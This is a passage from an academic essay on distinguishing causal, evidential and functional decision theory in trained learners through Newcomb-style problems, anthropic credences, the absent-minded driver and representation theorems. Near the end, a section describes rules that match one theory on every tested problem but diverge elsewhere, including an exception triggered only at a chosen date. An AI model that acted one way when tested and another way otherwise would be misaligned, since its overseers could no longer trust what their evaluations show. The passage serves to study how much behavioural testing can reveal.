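One-boxing is evidence against CDT only if the chooser is sure that the prediction has already happened. A predictor might forecast by simulating the chooser, and the simulated chooser would see the same boxes and face the same decision. A chooser who knows this can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its action causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, and CDT takes that effect into account.

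Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this idea can go. Suppose the chooser thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the simulation. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the chooser is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is the original. CDT therefore favors one-boxing by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This assumes that a simulated chooser wants the original to get the money. If it cared only about events inside the simulation, it would gain nothing from filling the real box.

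### A predictor that is right three times in four

A self-locating belief is a belief about which of several copies or simulations one is, or which moment one is in. Cooper and colleagues use a predictor that is only 75% accurate to show why such beliefs are controversial. The predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation takes only that box.

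A one-boxer finds the box full with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and a two-boxer with probability 0.25. Judged in advance, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. CDT's verdict depends on the chooser's credence (its degree of belief) that it is the simulation. If that credence is s, one-boxing is better by

```
s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000
```

| Credence in being the simulation | CDT favors |
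|---|---|
| 1/3 | One box, by $332,667 |
| 1/4 | One box, by $249,250 |
| 0 | Two boxes, by $1,000 |

The first two credences come from rival answers to a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once for heads and twice for tails, and a drug makes her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

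In the 75% problem, only the original chooses if the coin lands heads, while both the original and the simulation choose if it lands tails. A halfer gives tails a probability of 1/2 and splits it evenly between the two choosers, so its credence in being the simulation is 1/4. A thirder treats all three situations as equally likely, so its credence is 1/3. Philosophers have argued for more than two decades about which answer is right, and *Sleeping Beauty* (Ackermans, 2024) offers a new argument for thirding that is meant to end the dispute.

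Both rules favor one box here, but they can disagree when the transparent box holds more money. If it holds $400,000, a thirder following CDT still takes one box, because (1/3) × $1,000,000 is more than (2/3) × $400,000. A halfer following CDT takes both, because (1/4) × $1,000,000 is less than (3/4) × $400,000. EDT and FDT also recommend one box, because taking one has an expected value of $750,000, compared with $650,000 for taking both.

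The thirder's agreement with EDT here holds for any predictor that runs a simulation with probability q and otherwise guesses. Such a predictor's accuracy r is (1 + q)/2. A thirder's odds of being the simulation are q to 1, so CDT recommends one box when q times the prize exceeds the contents of the transparent box. Since q = 2r − 1, EDT has the same threshold. An observer therefore couldn't distinguish this kind of CDT from EDT in Newcomb's problem by varying the predictor's accuracy and the two sums of money.

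A halfer's choice also depends on how the predictor gets its accuracy. Suppose it always runs a simulation but predicts the opposite of the result a quarter of the time. It is still right 75% of the time, but there is always one simulation and one original, so halfers and thirders both have a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation. One-boxing in the simulation raises the chance of a full box by 0.5, which is worth $500,000. With $400,000 in the transparent box, the expected gain is 0.5 × $500,000 from one-boxing and 0.5 × $400,000 from two-boxing, so CDT recommends one box under either rule. A halfer would switch from two boxes to one when the method of prediction changed, while a thirder would take one box both times.

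### The absent-minded driver

Earlier work on forgetful decision makers shows why thirding suits CDT. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

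If he continues with probability p at each exit, his average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². Its maximum is 4/3, at p = 2/3. Will he still want to follow this plan when he reaches an exit?

On an average trip he reaches the first exit once and the second 2/3 of a time. Thirding therefore gives a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 that he is at the first. CDT considers changing only the present action and assumes that he would follow his plan at the other exit:

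- leave the highway: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- continue: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Both actions are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. In the terms used for Q-learning, the best policy is ratifiable.

Halfing gives a different result. It keeps the probability of each possible trip as it was at the start and divides it evenly among the exits reached on that trip. The driver leaves at the first exit on 1/3 of trips and reaches both on 2/3, so the probability that he is at the first is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Leaving is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so a halfer following CDT would abandon the best plan.

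EDT works the other way round. A driver following EDT treats his present choice of p as evidence that he uses the same p at the other exit. With halfing, each p is worth 4p − 3p², as it was before he set out, so he chooses 2/3. With thirding, trips on which he reaches both exits count double, and he continues only about 53% of the time.

A bet on the coin in Sleeping Beauty shows the same pairing. Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails. A halfer following CDT accepts, because she expects to gain 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 from this bet. But she loses twice after tails, so she loses $0.45 per experiment on average. A halfer following EDT refuses, because she foresees that if she accepted now, she would accept both times after tails. A thirder following CDT also refuses, because she expects to lose $0.30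 on this bet.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always survives reconsideration in this way, if the decision maker uses thirding and changes only the present action. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that explains why. When a policy changes slightly, the total payoff changes by roughly the sum of the effects of changing each choice separately, weighted by how often the agent expects to face that choice. Thirding weights the choices in the same proportions. In the driver's case, the slope of the total payoff is 4 − 6p, and the gain from continuing under CDT is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). If switching actions were a gain under CDT, shifting the whole policy slightly toward the better action would raise the total payoff, which is impossible if the policy is already the best one.

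Cooper and colleagues cite a similar theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in 2016 for "memoryless" environments, where an agent can use only its current observation. If every predictor in such an environment works by running a copy of the agent, a thirder following CDT could choose any policy that is optimal ex ante.

The theorem covers Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor always simulates the learner looking at a full box, and fills the real box if the simulated learner takes only that box. A learner that plans to take only the full box sees it once in the simulation and once in reality, so it assigns probability 1/2 to being the simulation and 1/2 to being the original. If it is the simulation, taking one box gets the original $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If it is the original, taking one box loses $1,000. CDT therefore favors taking one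 box by an expected $499,000, even though the learner can see the million. A learner that takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem may therefore be following CDT, if it thinks it may be in a simulation.

The parallel result for EDT requires halfing. Tewolde and colleagues state that a halfer following EDT could choose any ex ante optimal policy. They assume that a choice is evidence only about choices the agent makes with exactly the same information. Conitzer (2015) shows in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* that if a choice is also evidence about what the agent does with different but symmetric information, EDT agents will accept a set of bets that guarantees them a loss, whether they are halfers or thirders.

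### Predictors that run no simulation

A predictor might study the chooser's genes instead of running a simulation, or a twin might think the same way as the chooser. Cooper and colleagues describe such links with a *dependence function*, which gives the probability of each response by the predictor or twin for every policy the chooser might have. For the predictor that is right 75% of the time, the chance of a full box is 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the chooser's probability of taking one box. Cooper and colleagues then ask whether CDT can treat the link as if it came from simulations.

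In the main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, and a drug stops her from remembering the first decision. Her silence helps Dorothea only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea thinks that if she stays silent with probability p, Theodora will stay silent each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

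Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Under thirding, Dorothea's credence that she is simulated is 6/7, and CDT with this credence permits the ex ante optimal policy of staying silent about 88% of the time.

How well this works depends on the dependence function:

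- A finite number of simulations can reproduce it exactly only if it is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients.
- If it is merely continuous (free of jumps), models with more and more simulations can approximate it. Some sequence of the policies that CDT permits in these models then approaches the ex ante optimal ones.
- If it is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope at every policy, a model only has to match the response to small changes around the policy that the chooser expects to follow. CDT then permits every ex ante optimal policy.

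For differentiable functions, Cooper and colleagues also offer a rule without simulations, called generalized generalized thirding. It multiplies the expected number of times each predictor or twin acts by a weight for how strongly its behavior responds to the chooser's policy. In another version of the twins' problem, the dependence function contains a square root, which no finite number of simulations can reproduce. With one choice of weights, the rule gives Dorothea a credence of 5/6 in being Theodora at one of her two decisions. CDT then recommends always staying silent, which is the best policy here.

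The method fails if the predictor's response can change discontinuously with the agent's probability of acting. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance at all that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1, poisoned wine −100 and abstaining 0, so the best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy also expects the wine to be safe. If it is the real agent, drinking would gain 1. If it is the prediction, its action makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink. CDT therefore recommends drinking. Cooper and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the agent's self-locating beliefs, as long as it gives some credence to being the real agent and none to situations that can't arise.

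The agent and its simulation must also be able to randomize independently. In one example, an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor has put $3 in whichever box the agent's simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. If the agent and its simulation choose boxes by independent coin tosses, the agent makes $0.50 on average. If their tosses always match, the box the agent takes is always empty, so the best policy is to refuse both. But an agent that expects to refuse thinks each box has an even chance of holding the $3. If it is the real agent, it would expect to gain $0.50 by taking one, so CDT does not permit refusing.

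### Whether the beliefs are contrived

A critic could complain that Cooper and colleagues choose beliefs to make CDT give the answer they want. They openly look for beliefs that justify good policies, but they don't allow those beliefs to depend on the payoffs. They also suggest that whether an agent should identify with something might depend only on how that thing behaves. A prediction that always matches the agent's choice would then count as a copy of the agent, even if nobody ran a simulation.

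I find this hard to accept as an account of belief, for two reasons the proposal itself supplies.

Many sets of weights lead to the same choices but different credences. For the 75% predictor, a thirder's credence in being the simulation is 1/3 in one model and 1/2 in the other, though the threshold for one-boxing is the same in both. The agent may also be able to see who it is. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who wear differently colored shoes. A twin who looks down knows which one she is, so ordinary self-locating beliefs give CDT no reason to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues' rule still lets her give some credence to being the other twin.

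The complaint is weaker when the chooser is a program that the predictor could run. Tewolde and colleagues note that many users may run the same program at once, and that someone may simulate it to check that it will be trustworthy later. A program that suspects it is being simulated may therefore be right.

An experimenter can use this difference by giving the learner convincing evidence that the predictor worked only from old records and never ran a simulation. A CDT learner that took one box because it thought it might be simulated would then take both. An EDT or FDT learner would still take one, as long as the predictor was equally accurate. If the learner keeps taking one box, CDT can fit its choices only if the learner has the kind of belief that the twin with the colored shoes would need.

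### Worse policies that CDT also permits

CDT with thirding permits every ex ante optimal policy, but it can also permit much worse ones. If the driver instead gets 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both, the average payoff is (1 − p) + 2p², where p is the probability of continuing at each exit. The best policy is always to continue, which earns 2.

Suppose, however, that the driver expects to leave at every exit. He must be at the first one, since he would never get past it. Leaving earns 1. If he continued, he would expect to leave at the second exit and earn 0. Under CDT he should therefore leave, so the policy of always leaving is ratifiable, although it earns half as much as the best policy. Continuing with probability 1/4 is also ratifiable. Thirding then gives a probability of 0.8 that he is at the first exit, and both actions are worth 0.8. This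 policy earns 0.875 on average, the lowest average for any value of p. Dorothea's case is similar. CDT permits her never to stay silent. It also permits her to stay silent about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy she could have.

A halfer following EDT would always continue in this version of the driver's problem, because he compares the results of using each value of p at both exits. EDT can also permit a suboptimal policy when the agent has to coordinate choices that it makes with different information. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' games, it permits a policy worth 1 when the best is worth 1.25.

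The main dispute is whether the driver should treat his present choice as a one-off. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that the original example contains no paradox, because planning a trip and acting at an exit involve different considerations. They hold that the driver at an exit controls only what he does there. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, ask in reply why he should think that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

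A learner that always continues in the modified problem could be following any of the three theories. Always leaving is more informative, because FDT and EDT with halfing both recommend continuing, but a learner might also leave because it failed to find the better policy. The average payoff has a slope of 4p − 1, so a learner that improves its policy in small steps from any p below 1/4 will end up always leaving. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the policies CDT permits with thirding are exactly those that meet the standard slope conditions for a maximum, so a search that follows the slope can stop at any of them. They also show that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method finds it quickly in every large problem.

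An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing the learner that always continuing earns 2, then putting it back at an exit while it expects to leave. If it had only failed to find the better policy, it should now continue. A learner following CDT would still leave, as long as it still expected to leave at the other exit.

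## Fitting a theory when beliefs and values are unknown

A learner's choice depends on its decision theory, its beliefs and its values, so an observer who sees only one choice can fit any decision theory to it by adjusting the assumed beliefs and values. CDT can fit one-boxing if we assume the learner has self-locating beliefs, and several simpler adjustments also work.

In Newcomb's problem, one condition covers all three theories. Let g be how much more probable a full box is under one-boxing than under two-boxing. Let v be what the learner would pay just to leave the transparent box alone, perhaps because it values being a one-boxer. If the learner's utility is otherwise proportional to money, one-boxing is better when

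```
g × (prize in opaque box) + v > (contents of transparent box)
```

EDT, CDT and FDT differ only in how they calculate g. With a 99% accurate predictor and the usual causal graph, g is 0.98 for EDT and FDT and 0 for CDT. But a single choice gives the observer a single inequality in which both g and v are unknown. With the standard prizes, the examples given earlier, and a similar one for FDT, become assumptions about g or v:

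| Choice | Theory to keep | What the observer can suppose |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | EDT | The learner puts the predictor's accuracy below 0.5005, so g is below 0.001 |
| Two boxes | FDT | The learner thinks the predictor hardly responds to its decision rule, so g is below 0.001 |
| One box | CDT | The learner thinks its action influences the prediction, so g is above 0.001 |
| One box | CDT | The learner values being a one-boxer at more than $1,000 |

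Some philosophers defend using an unusual causal model as the right way to apply causal decision theory (CDT). Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Unlike ordinary models, his "reflexive" models represent how the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its action. Someone who took one box for Spohn's reasons would still be following CDT.

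### Two graphs for the twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it is harder to say whether an adjustment changes the learner's beliefs or its theory. MacDermott and colleagues draw one graph for physical causes and another for logical ones. Slightly simplified, they are:

```
Physical
source code → learner's rule → learner's action → payoff
source code → twin's rule    → twin's action    → payoff

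Logical
learner's rule → learner's action            → payoff
learner's rule → twin's rule → twin's action → payoff
```

Intervening on the learner's rule is updateless CDT when done in the physical graph and FDT when done in the logical graph. This difference in graphs is why updateless CDT defects and FDT cooperates. An observer who counted the graph as one of the learner's beliefs would call them a single theory.

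CDT's formula, which intervenes on the action, can also recommend cooperating. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing the arrow from rule to action in the logical graph, so that choosing an action logically determines the rule. Intervening on the action then changes the twin's action too. They classify the resulting theory as an updateful version of FDT, but it could equally be described as CDT with a strange causal belief.

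An observer has good reason to treat the logical arrow as part of the theory. People who disagree about a physical arrow expect different results from some experiment, but two learners that used the physical and logical graphs could agree about every experiment. Both could accept that a fault in the learner's compiled policy would leave the twin's unchanged, and that editing the shared source code before compilation would change both policies. If the observer allows only beliefs that an experiment could test, a cooperating CDT learner must either think that its action physically influences its twin's action or have unusual values.

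A CDT learner doesn't need very unusual values to cooperate with its twin. Cooperating costs the learner $1,000 and gives the twin an extra $1,000,000, whatever the twin does, so a CDT learner cooperates if it values a dollar for its twin at more than a tenth of a cent for itself. An EDT learner that wants only its own money cooperates if its cooperation raises the probability that its twin cooperates by more than 0.001. Changing the two amounts cannot show which explanation is right. For example, a CDT learner that values a dollar for its twin at 30 cents for itself always makes the same choice as a selfish EDT learner whose cooperation raises the probability that its twin cooperates by 0.3.

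A control condition could distinguish an EDT learner from a CDT learner that cares about its twin. In this condition, a coin toss picks the twin's action, but the twin still collects its winnings. The EDT learner would defect because its action is no longer evidence about the twin's. The CDT learner would still cooperate.

Economists have studied a similar problem in people. Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, model players who act as if their choice affected their opponent's. They prove that behavior across prisoner's dilemmas essentially determines the model's parameters. Their *Supplement to "Magical Thinking"* (2016) shows that in these games the model is distinct from standard models of altruism, dislike of inequality and reciprocity. Observing behavior in many games with different payoffs can therefore reveal more than observing it in a single game.

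### Holding beliefs and values fixed

An observer can limit which beliefs and values may be assumed to make a theory fit by measuring the learner's beliefs separately, or by requiring one set of beliefs and values to explain many choices.

Without such restrictions, a perfect fit can be worthless. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward function that fits any behavior by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. If a learner takes one box 80% of the time, its rewards are log 0.8 = −0.22 for one box and log 0.2 = −1.61 for two. A softmax learner with these rewards and a temperature of 1 takes one box 80% of the time. But the rewards only restate its behavior, so they give no reason to expect that behavior to change if the stakes change.

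More information narrows the possibilities. The same paper describes research that could treat professional tennis players' goal as known, and so could infer their beliefs about how the direction of their serve affected their chance of winning. Conversely, the paper reports that if an agent's beliefs are accurate, observing it in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant. These methods assume a rule by which the agent turns beliefs and rewards into choices, so an observer who wants to identify that rule has to learn the beliefs or values some other way.

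Suppose the observer has established that a learner believes the predictor is 99% accurate and that its own action has no influence on the prediction. The observer does not know v, the value the learner places on leaving the transparent box alone, but assumes that it stays the same. The learner faces two Newcomb problems with $1,000 in the transparent box and different prizes in the opaque one:

| Opaque prize | EDT takes one box if | CDT takes one box if |
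|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | v is above −$979,000 | v is above $1,000 |
| $100 | v is above $902 | v is above $1,000 |

If the learner takes one box when the prize is large and two boxes when it is small, CDT can explain either choice alone but not the two together, since v would have to be both above and below $1,000. EDT and FDT explain both choices with v = 0.

A defender of CDT could reply that $1,000 matters less to a learner that expects to become a millionaire. The experimenter can rule out this explanation by paying in lottery tickets for a single fixed prize. The probability of winning is proportional to the number of tickets, so each ticket adds the same expected utility, however the learner feels about money. The defender could also say that v rises with the opaque prize. The observer then has to decide how far values may vary between problems, because any behavior can be explained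 if they may vary without limit.

Changing the stakes does not help if g is unknown. A CDT learner that thinks its action influences the prediction can have g = 0.98, and would then match an ordinary EDT learner at any stakes. An EDT learner that thinks the predictor guesses at random would match an ordinary CDT learner. The observer therefore has to measure g, and could do so with two sets of small bets:

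- To find EDT's g, let the learner choose, then offer it bets on the opaque box before anyone opens it.
- To find CDT's g, assign the learner one box or two by a coin toss that the predictor could not foresee, then offer the same bets.

Suppose the odds that the learner accepts imply g = 0.98 when it chooses and g = 0 when the coin chooses. If it wants the money, EDT then recommends one box and CDT two, so its choice can distinguish between the two theories. The bets don't favor either theory. They come after the predictor has filled the box, and if the predictor ignored them, placing a bet neither affects what is in the box nor gives evidence about it.

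The first set of bets has a practical problem. A learner that always takes one box never reveals what odds it would accept after taking two. The observer could ask the learner to bet on other learners' boxes, but the learner might think that the predictor understands other learners better or worse than it understands this one.

### Recovering beliefs from preferences

Decision theorists have a more general method, which uses representation theorems. A representation theorem states conditions on an agent's preferences under which the agent ranks options as if it were maximizing expected utility, for some beliefs and some utility function. If the theorem also shows that only one set of beliefs fits those preferences, an observer who knew enough of the agent's preferences could recover its beliefs.

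Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, proves a theorem that covers both CDT and EDT. It starts from two rankings of propositions under different suppositions, one by likelihood and one by desirability. The likelihood ranking, for example, compares how likely a box is to be full supposing that one takes one box with how likely it is to be full supposing that one takes two. If the rankings satisfy seven axioms, they determine a unique probability for every proposition under every supposition, and a utility function that is unique apart from its unit and zero point.

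The theorem does not specify what kind of supposition the agent uses. We get EDT if we add a condition that makes supposition the same as conditioning, and CDT if we add conditions that make supposition causal. Joyce concludes that the two theories agree about what makes outcomes valuable but disagree about the standpoint from which to judge an action.

Joyce's approach also weakens one way of reconciling two-boxing with EDT, which is to suppose that the agent is already certain it will take both boxes. Joyce replaces ordinary conditional probability with a Rényi–Popper measure, a more general kind that can be defined even when conditioning on events of probability zero. The agent can then still judge that one-boxing would be better news, so certainty alone no longer makes its two-boxing consistent with EDT.

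Joyce's theorem takes a preference ranking and a separate likelihood ranking as inputs, so an observer who has only choices lacks the second. Joyce thinks it is a mistake to reduce the rules of rational belief to rules about preference. The theorem also requires the rankings to be complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two items, although Joyce says that decision theorists should eventually drop this requirement. Finally, it requires that a proposition can always be divided into less likely ones, so there are infinitely many comparisons to make.

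Earlier theorems for CDT required even stranger assumptions. Brad Armendt's version relied on a theory in which, for any two events, some act could make up for the difference between them. Joyce asks what act could make someone indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes and a thousand years of peace.

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) infer causal beliefs from preferences alone. Their agent ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the box is empty, take one box". Suppose that if nobody intervened, the learner would take both boxes and the opaque box would be empty. We ask it to compare two interventions: taking one box, and taking one box while also filling the opaque box. If it is indifferent, it apparently thinks taking one box would fill the opaque box anyway. If it prefers the second, it thinks taking one box would leave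 the opaque box empty.

The learner might also be indifferent because it does not care about the money. Halpern and Piermont show that preferences determine a unique causal model only under a stronger condition that excludes such cases. Even then, the model is unique only for circumstances that matter to the agent's choices. They also assume that the agent knows for certain how the variables affect each other and is uncertain only about outside factors.

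Halpern and Piermont's method assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility under interventions, as CDT does, but a violation of the axioms can show that this assumption is wrong. The first axiom implies that an agent that prefers two boxes if the opaque box is full, and also if it is empty, must prefer two boxes when it doesn't know which. An EDT learner that takes one box in Newcomb's problem would take both if it knew the contents. If its conditional preferences match those choices, it violates the axiom, and no causal model, probabilities and utilities can represent its preferences as the method requires. An observer could then reject this form of CDT without knowing the learner's beliefs or values.

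The method needs a lot of data. Suppose there are only three variables with two values each: an outside factor, the learner's action and the contents of the box. There are then eight possible situations and nine ways to intervene on the action and the box, counting doing nothing. A conditional action assigns one of the nine interventions to each of the eight situations, so the learner would have to rank 9⁸, or about 43 million, conditional actions.

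Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, uses bets instead. The agent chooses a policy that sets some variables, then bets on the rest. Schenone contrasts betting on a man's earnings after observing that he got a college degree with betting on them after forcing him to get one. In the agent's view, one variable causes another if changing the first while holding everything else fixed changes how the agent bets on the second. Under Schenone's axioms, exactly one causal graph represents the agent's bets.

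Schenone assumes that the agent bets to maximize expected utility, but the bets alone do not show how it would choose in Newcomb's problem, because CDT and EDT recommend the same bets as long as betting neither affects the variable being bet on nor gives evidence about it. An experimenter who sets the variables from outside could therefore use Schenone's method to find the learner's causal graph without assuming CDT. The experimenter could then use the graph to work out what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem and compare that with what the learner does.

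Schenone's method needs fewer comparisons than Halpern and Piermont's. With three two-valued variables there are 27 policies, and the agent has to rank all the possible bets under each of the 19 that leave something to bet on. The list of variables must include every common cause. If the observer left out the learner's decision rule, which affects both its action and the prediction, no graph of the remaining variables would represent the learner's bets correctly. Schenone also assumes that every combination of values has positive probability, which excludes an infallible predictor. Schenone intends the axioms as standards for a statistical model and doesn't claim that people follow them. A trained learner might not follow them.

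Choice frequencies are easier to collect from a learner than complete rankings. Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, use such random choice data to identify an agent's causal graph, even if the graph is mistaken. They too assume a particular account of how the agent uses its graph to predict and choose.

### When the theory is known but the world model is not

Even an observer who knows which decision theory an agent follows may be unable to predict its choices in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI has a causal model of the world and maximizes expected utility under interventions in it. They also assume the AI is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of each decision in the training environment are correct. The observer sees the AI's inputs, decisions and utility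 in that environment, and tries to predict its decisions after the environment changes.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients recover with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1, so the AI favors treatment 1. Doctors then give every patient a second drug that sets their blood pressure to a level that 40% of them had anyway. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match the training data exactly but disagree about the second drug:

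| | Recovery in training | With second drug, model A | With second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A would keep using treatment 1, and one with model B would switch to treatment 0. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has.

Their Theorem 1 states exactly when the observer can rule out a decision after an intervention of this kind. Where the training data give no information, the observer assumes the worst about some alternative and the best about the decision in question. If the alternative is still better, the AI will not take that decision. If no alternative passes this test, the data do not rule the decision out, and for each alternative, some model that matches the data makes the decision better than that alternative while another makes it worse.

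The training data show how patients respond at the new blood pressure only for the 40% who already had it. All of them recover with treatment 1, and half of them with treatment 0. These patients contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage in the overall recovery rate. The other 60% of patients could all recover with treatment 0 and none with treatment 1, or the reverse. In the AI's model, the advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

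Bellot and colleagues report the worst case for each treatment relative to the other, which is −0.4 for treatment 1 and −0.8 for treatment 0. If either number were above zero, the observer could rule out the other treatment. If recovery rates among patients who already had the new blood pressure stayed the same, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if those patients made up more than two thirds of all patients.

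The bounds are wider if the observer knows less about the AI, or the AI knows less about the change:

| Assumption | Worst case for treatment 1 | Worst case for treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the training data | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs may differ from the data by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own measure of health, which is positive for at least 90% of patients who recover | −0.64 | −0.82 |
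| It knows that the causes of blood pressure have changed, but not how | −1 | −1 |

In the last case, the training data give no information about which treatment the AI will prefer. The bounds tighten if the observer also sees the AI in environments where experimenters have set some of the relevant variables, or knows something about the causal structure.

For a learner trained on ordinary tasks, Newcomb's problem is also a new environment. Its training record may not show whether its action influences the prediction in its world model, so an observer who assumed it follows CDT could not be sure what it would do. If it then took one box, the observer could conclude either that it does not follow CDT or that the assumed world model is wrong.

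Observing responses to many different interventions can remove this uncertainty in some environments. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem about agents that have a known utility function and respond almost optimally to every local intervention on their environment. With some technical exceptions, their responses determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects their utility. If the responses are perfectly optimal, the model is exact.

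The environments in that theorem respond only to the agent's decisions, so CDT, EDT and FDT agree there under the assumptions discussed earlier. An observer could therefore learn the learner's beliefs about ordinary causes before knowing its decision theory, and then use those beliefs to interpret its choices in Newcomb's problem. But nothing in the theorem's environments depends on a forecast of the learner's choices, so the observer would have to measure separately how well the learner thinks a predictor can forecast them, for instance with bets on the opaque box.

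## What a finite set of tests can establish

Suppose an observer has measured what a learner believes and wants, so that each decision theory gives a definite recommendation in every problem. The observer can still run only a finite number of tests. A handful of choices can identify the learner's decision theory if it must be one of a few known theories, but no finite number of choices can identify the rule it follows if that could be any rule at all.

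### Choosing from a list

Suppose an observer has a list of k theories and, for each pair, a problem on which the two disagree. If the learner never makes mistakes, k − 1 of these problems are enough to tell the theories apart. All the theories start in one group. As long as some group contains at least two theories, the observer can add a problem on which two of them disagree, which splits the group. Each problem adds at least one group, so after at most k − 1 problems every theory is in a group of its own.

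Telling CDT, EDT and FDT apart therefore takes two problems, such as Newcomb's problem and transparent Newcomb. Adding updateless CDT, updateless EDT and updateful FDT brings the number of theories to six. Transparent Newcomb, XOR blackmail and the twin dilemma sort these into five groups, provided that updateful FDT refuses to pay the blackmailer, as MacDermott and colleagues' expectation implies. FDT and updateless EDT share a group because they make the same choices in all three problems, so repeating the problems doesn't separate them.

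Learners also make mistakes or explore at random. Suppose a learner gives its theory's answer 90% of the time and the other answer 10% of the time, independently on each trial. Four one-box choices in Newcomb's problem have probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 if it follows EDT and 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 if it follows CDT, so they favor EDT over CDT by 6,561 to 1. Each one-box choice multiplies the odds by 9 and each two-box choice divides them by 9, so three one-box choices and one two-box choice would favor EDT by only 81 to 1. An observer who initially thought CDT a thousand times as likely as EDT should favor EDT by about 6.6 to 1 after four one-box choices.

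These odds depend heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the learner misunderstands the wording in a way that reverses its usual answer on every trial. Four one-box choices then favor EDT by only about 98 to 1. More repeats cannot raise the odds above 99 to 1, because a CDT learner that misunderstood the wording would produce the same record. Rewording the problem, or using a different one where EDT and CDT recommend different choices, would help more than repeating it.

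### Rules with exceptions

The odds also compare only the theories on the list. Yudkowsky describes an agent that follows CDT except on Newcomb's problem, where it takes one box. It matches CDT on any set of tests that leaves out Newcomb's problem. An observer who added that problem would detect this exception but could miss others. For any finite set of tests, we can write a rule that follows CDT on every problem in the set and does something else on a problem outside it.

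A CDT agent could have a reason to adopt such a rule. If it expects to face Newcomb's problem and can rewrite its code before the predictor examines it, adding the exception causes the predictor to fill the box. By CDT's standards, the rewrite is worth $1,000,000 and staying the same is worth $1,000. Yudkowsky adds that the agent might prefer some third rule to both.

An exception can also depend on the date and time. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a superintelligence threatens to kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two labeled boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. The agent saves her by adding an exception to its code that applies only between 7 and 8 a.m. on July 3, 2109. Someone who offered it the same boxes an hour earlier would see it maximize expected utility as usual.

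With 20 possible problems and two actions in each, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, rules that never randomize. Error-free tests on ten of these problems rule out all but 1,024 of the rules. On any untested problem, exactly half of the remaining rules recommend each action, so the results don't help predict what the algorithm will do there unless the observer has reason to think some rules are more likely than others.

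If a learner follows CDT in all 59 problems drawn at random from a large collection, an observer can be fairly confident that it departs from CDT in less than 5% of that collection. A learner that departed in 5% or more would have less than a 5% chance of following CDT in all 59. The result does not cover problems outside the collection, or the same problems at another time.

### Machines with hidden memory

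Edward Moore proved a similar result in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the state determines the output. An experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but cannot see the state.

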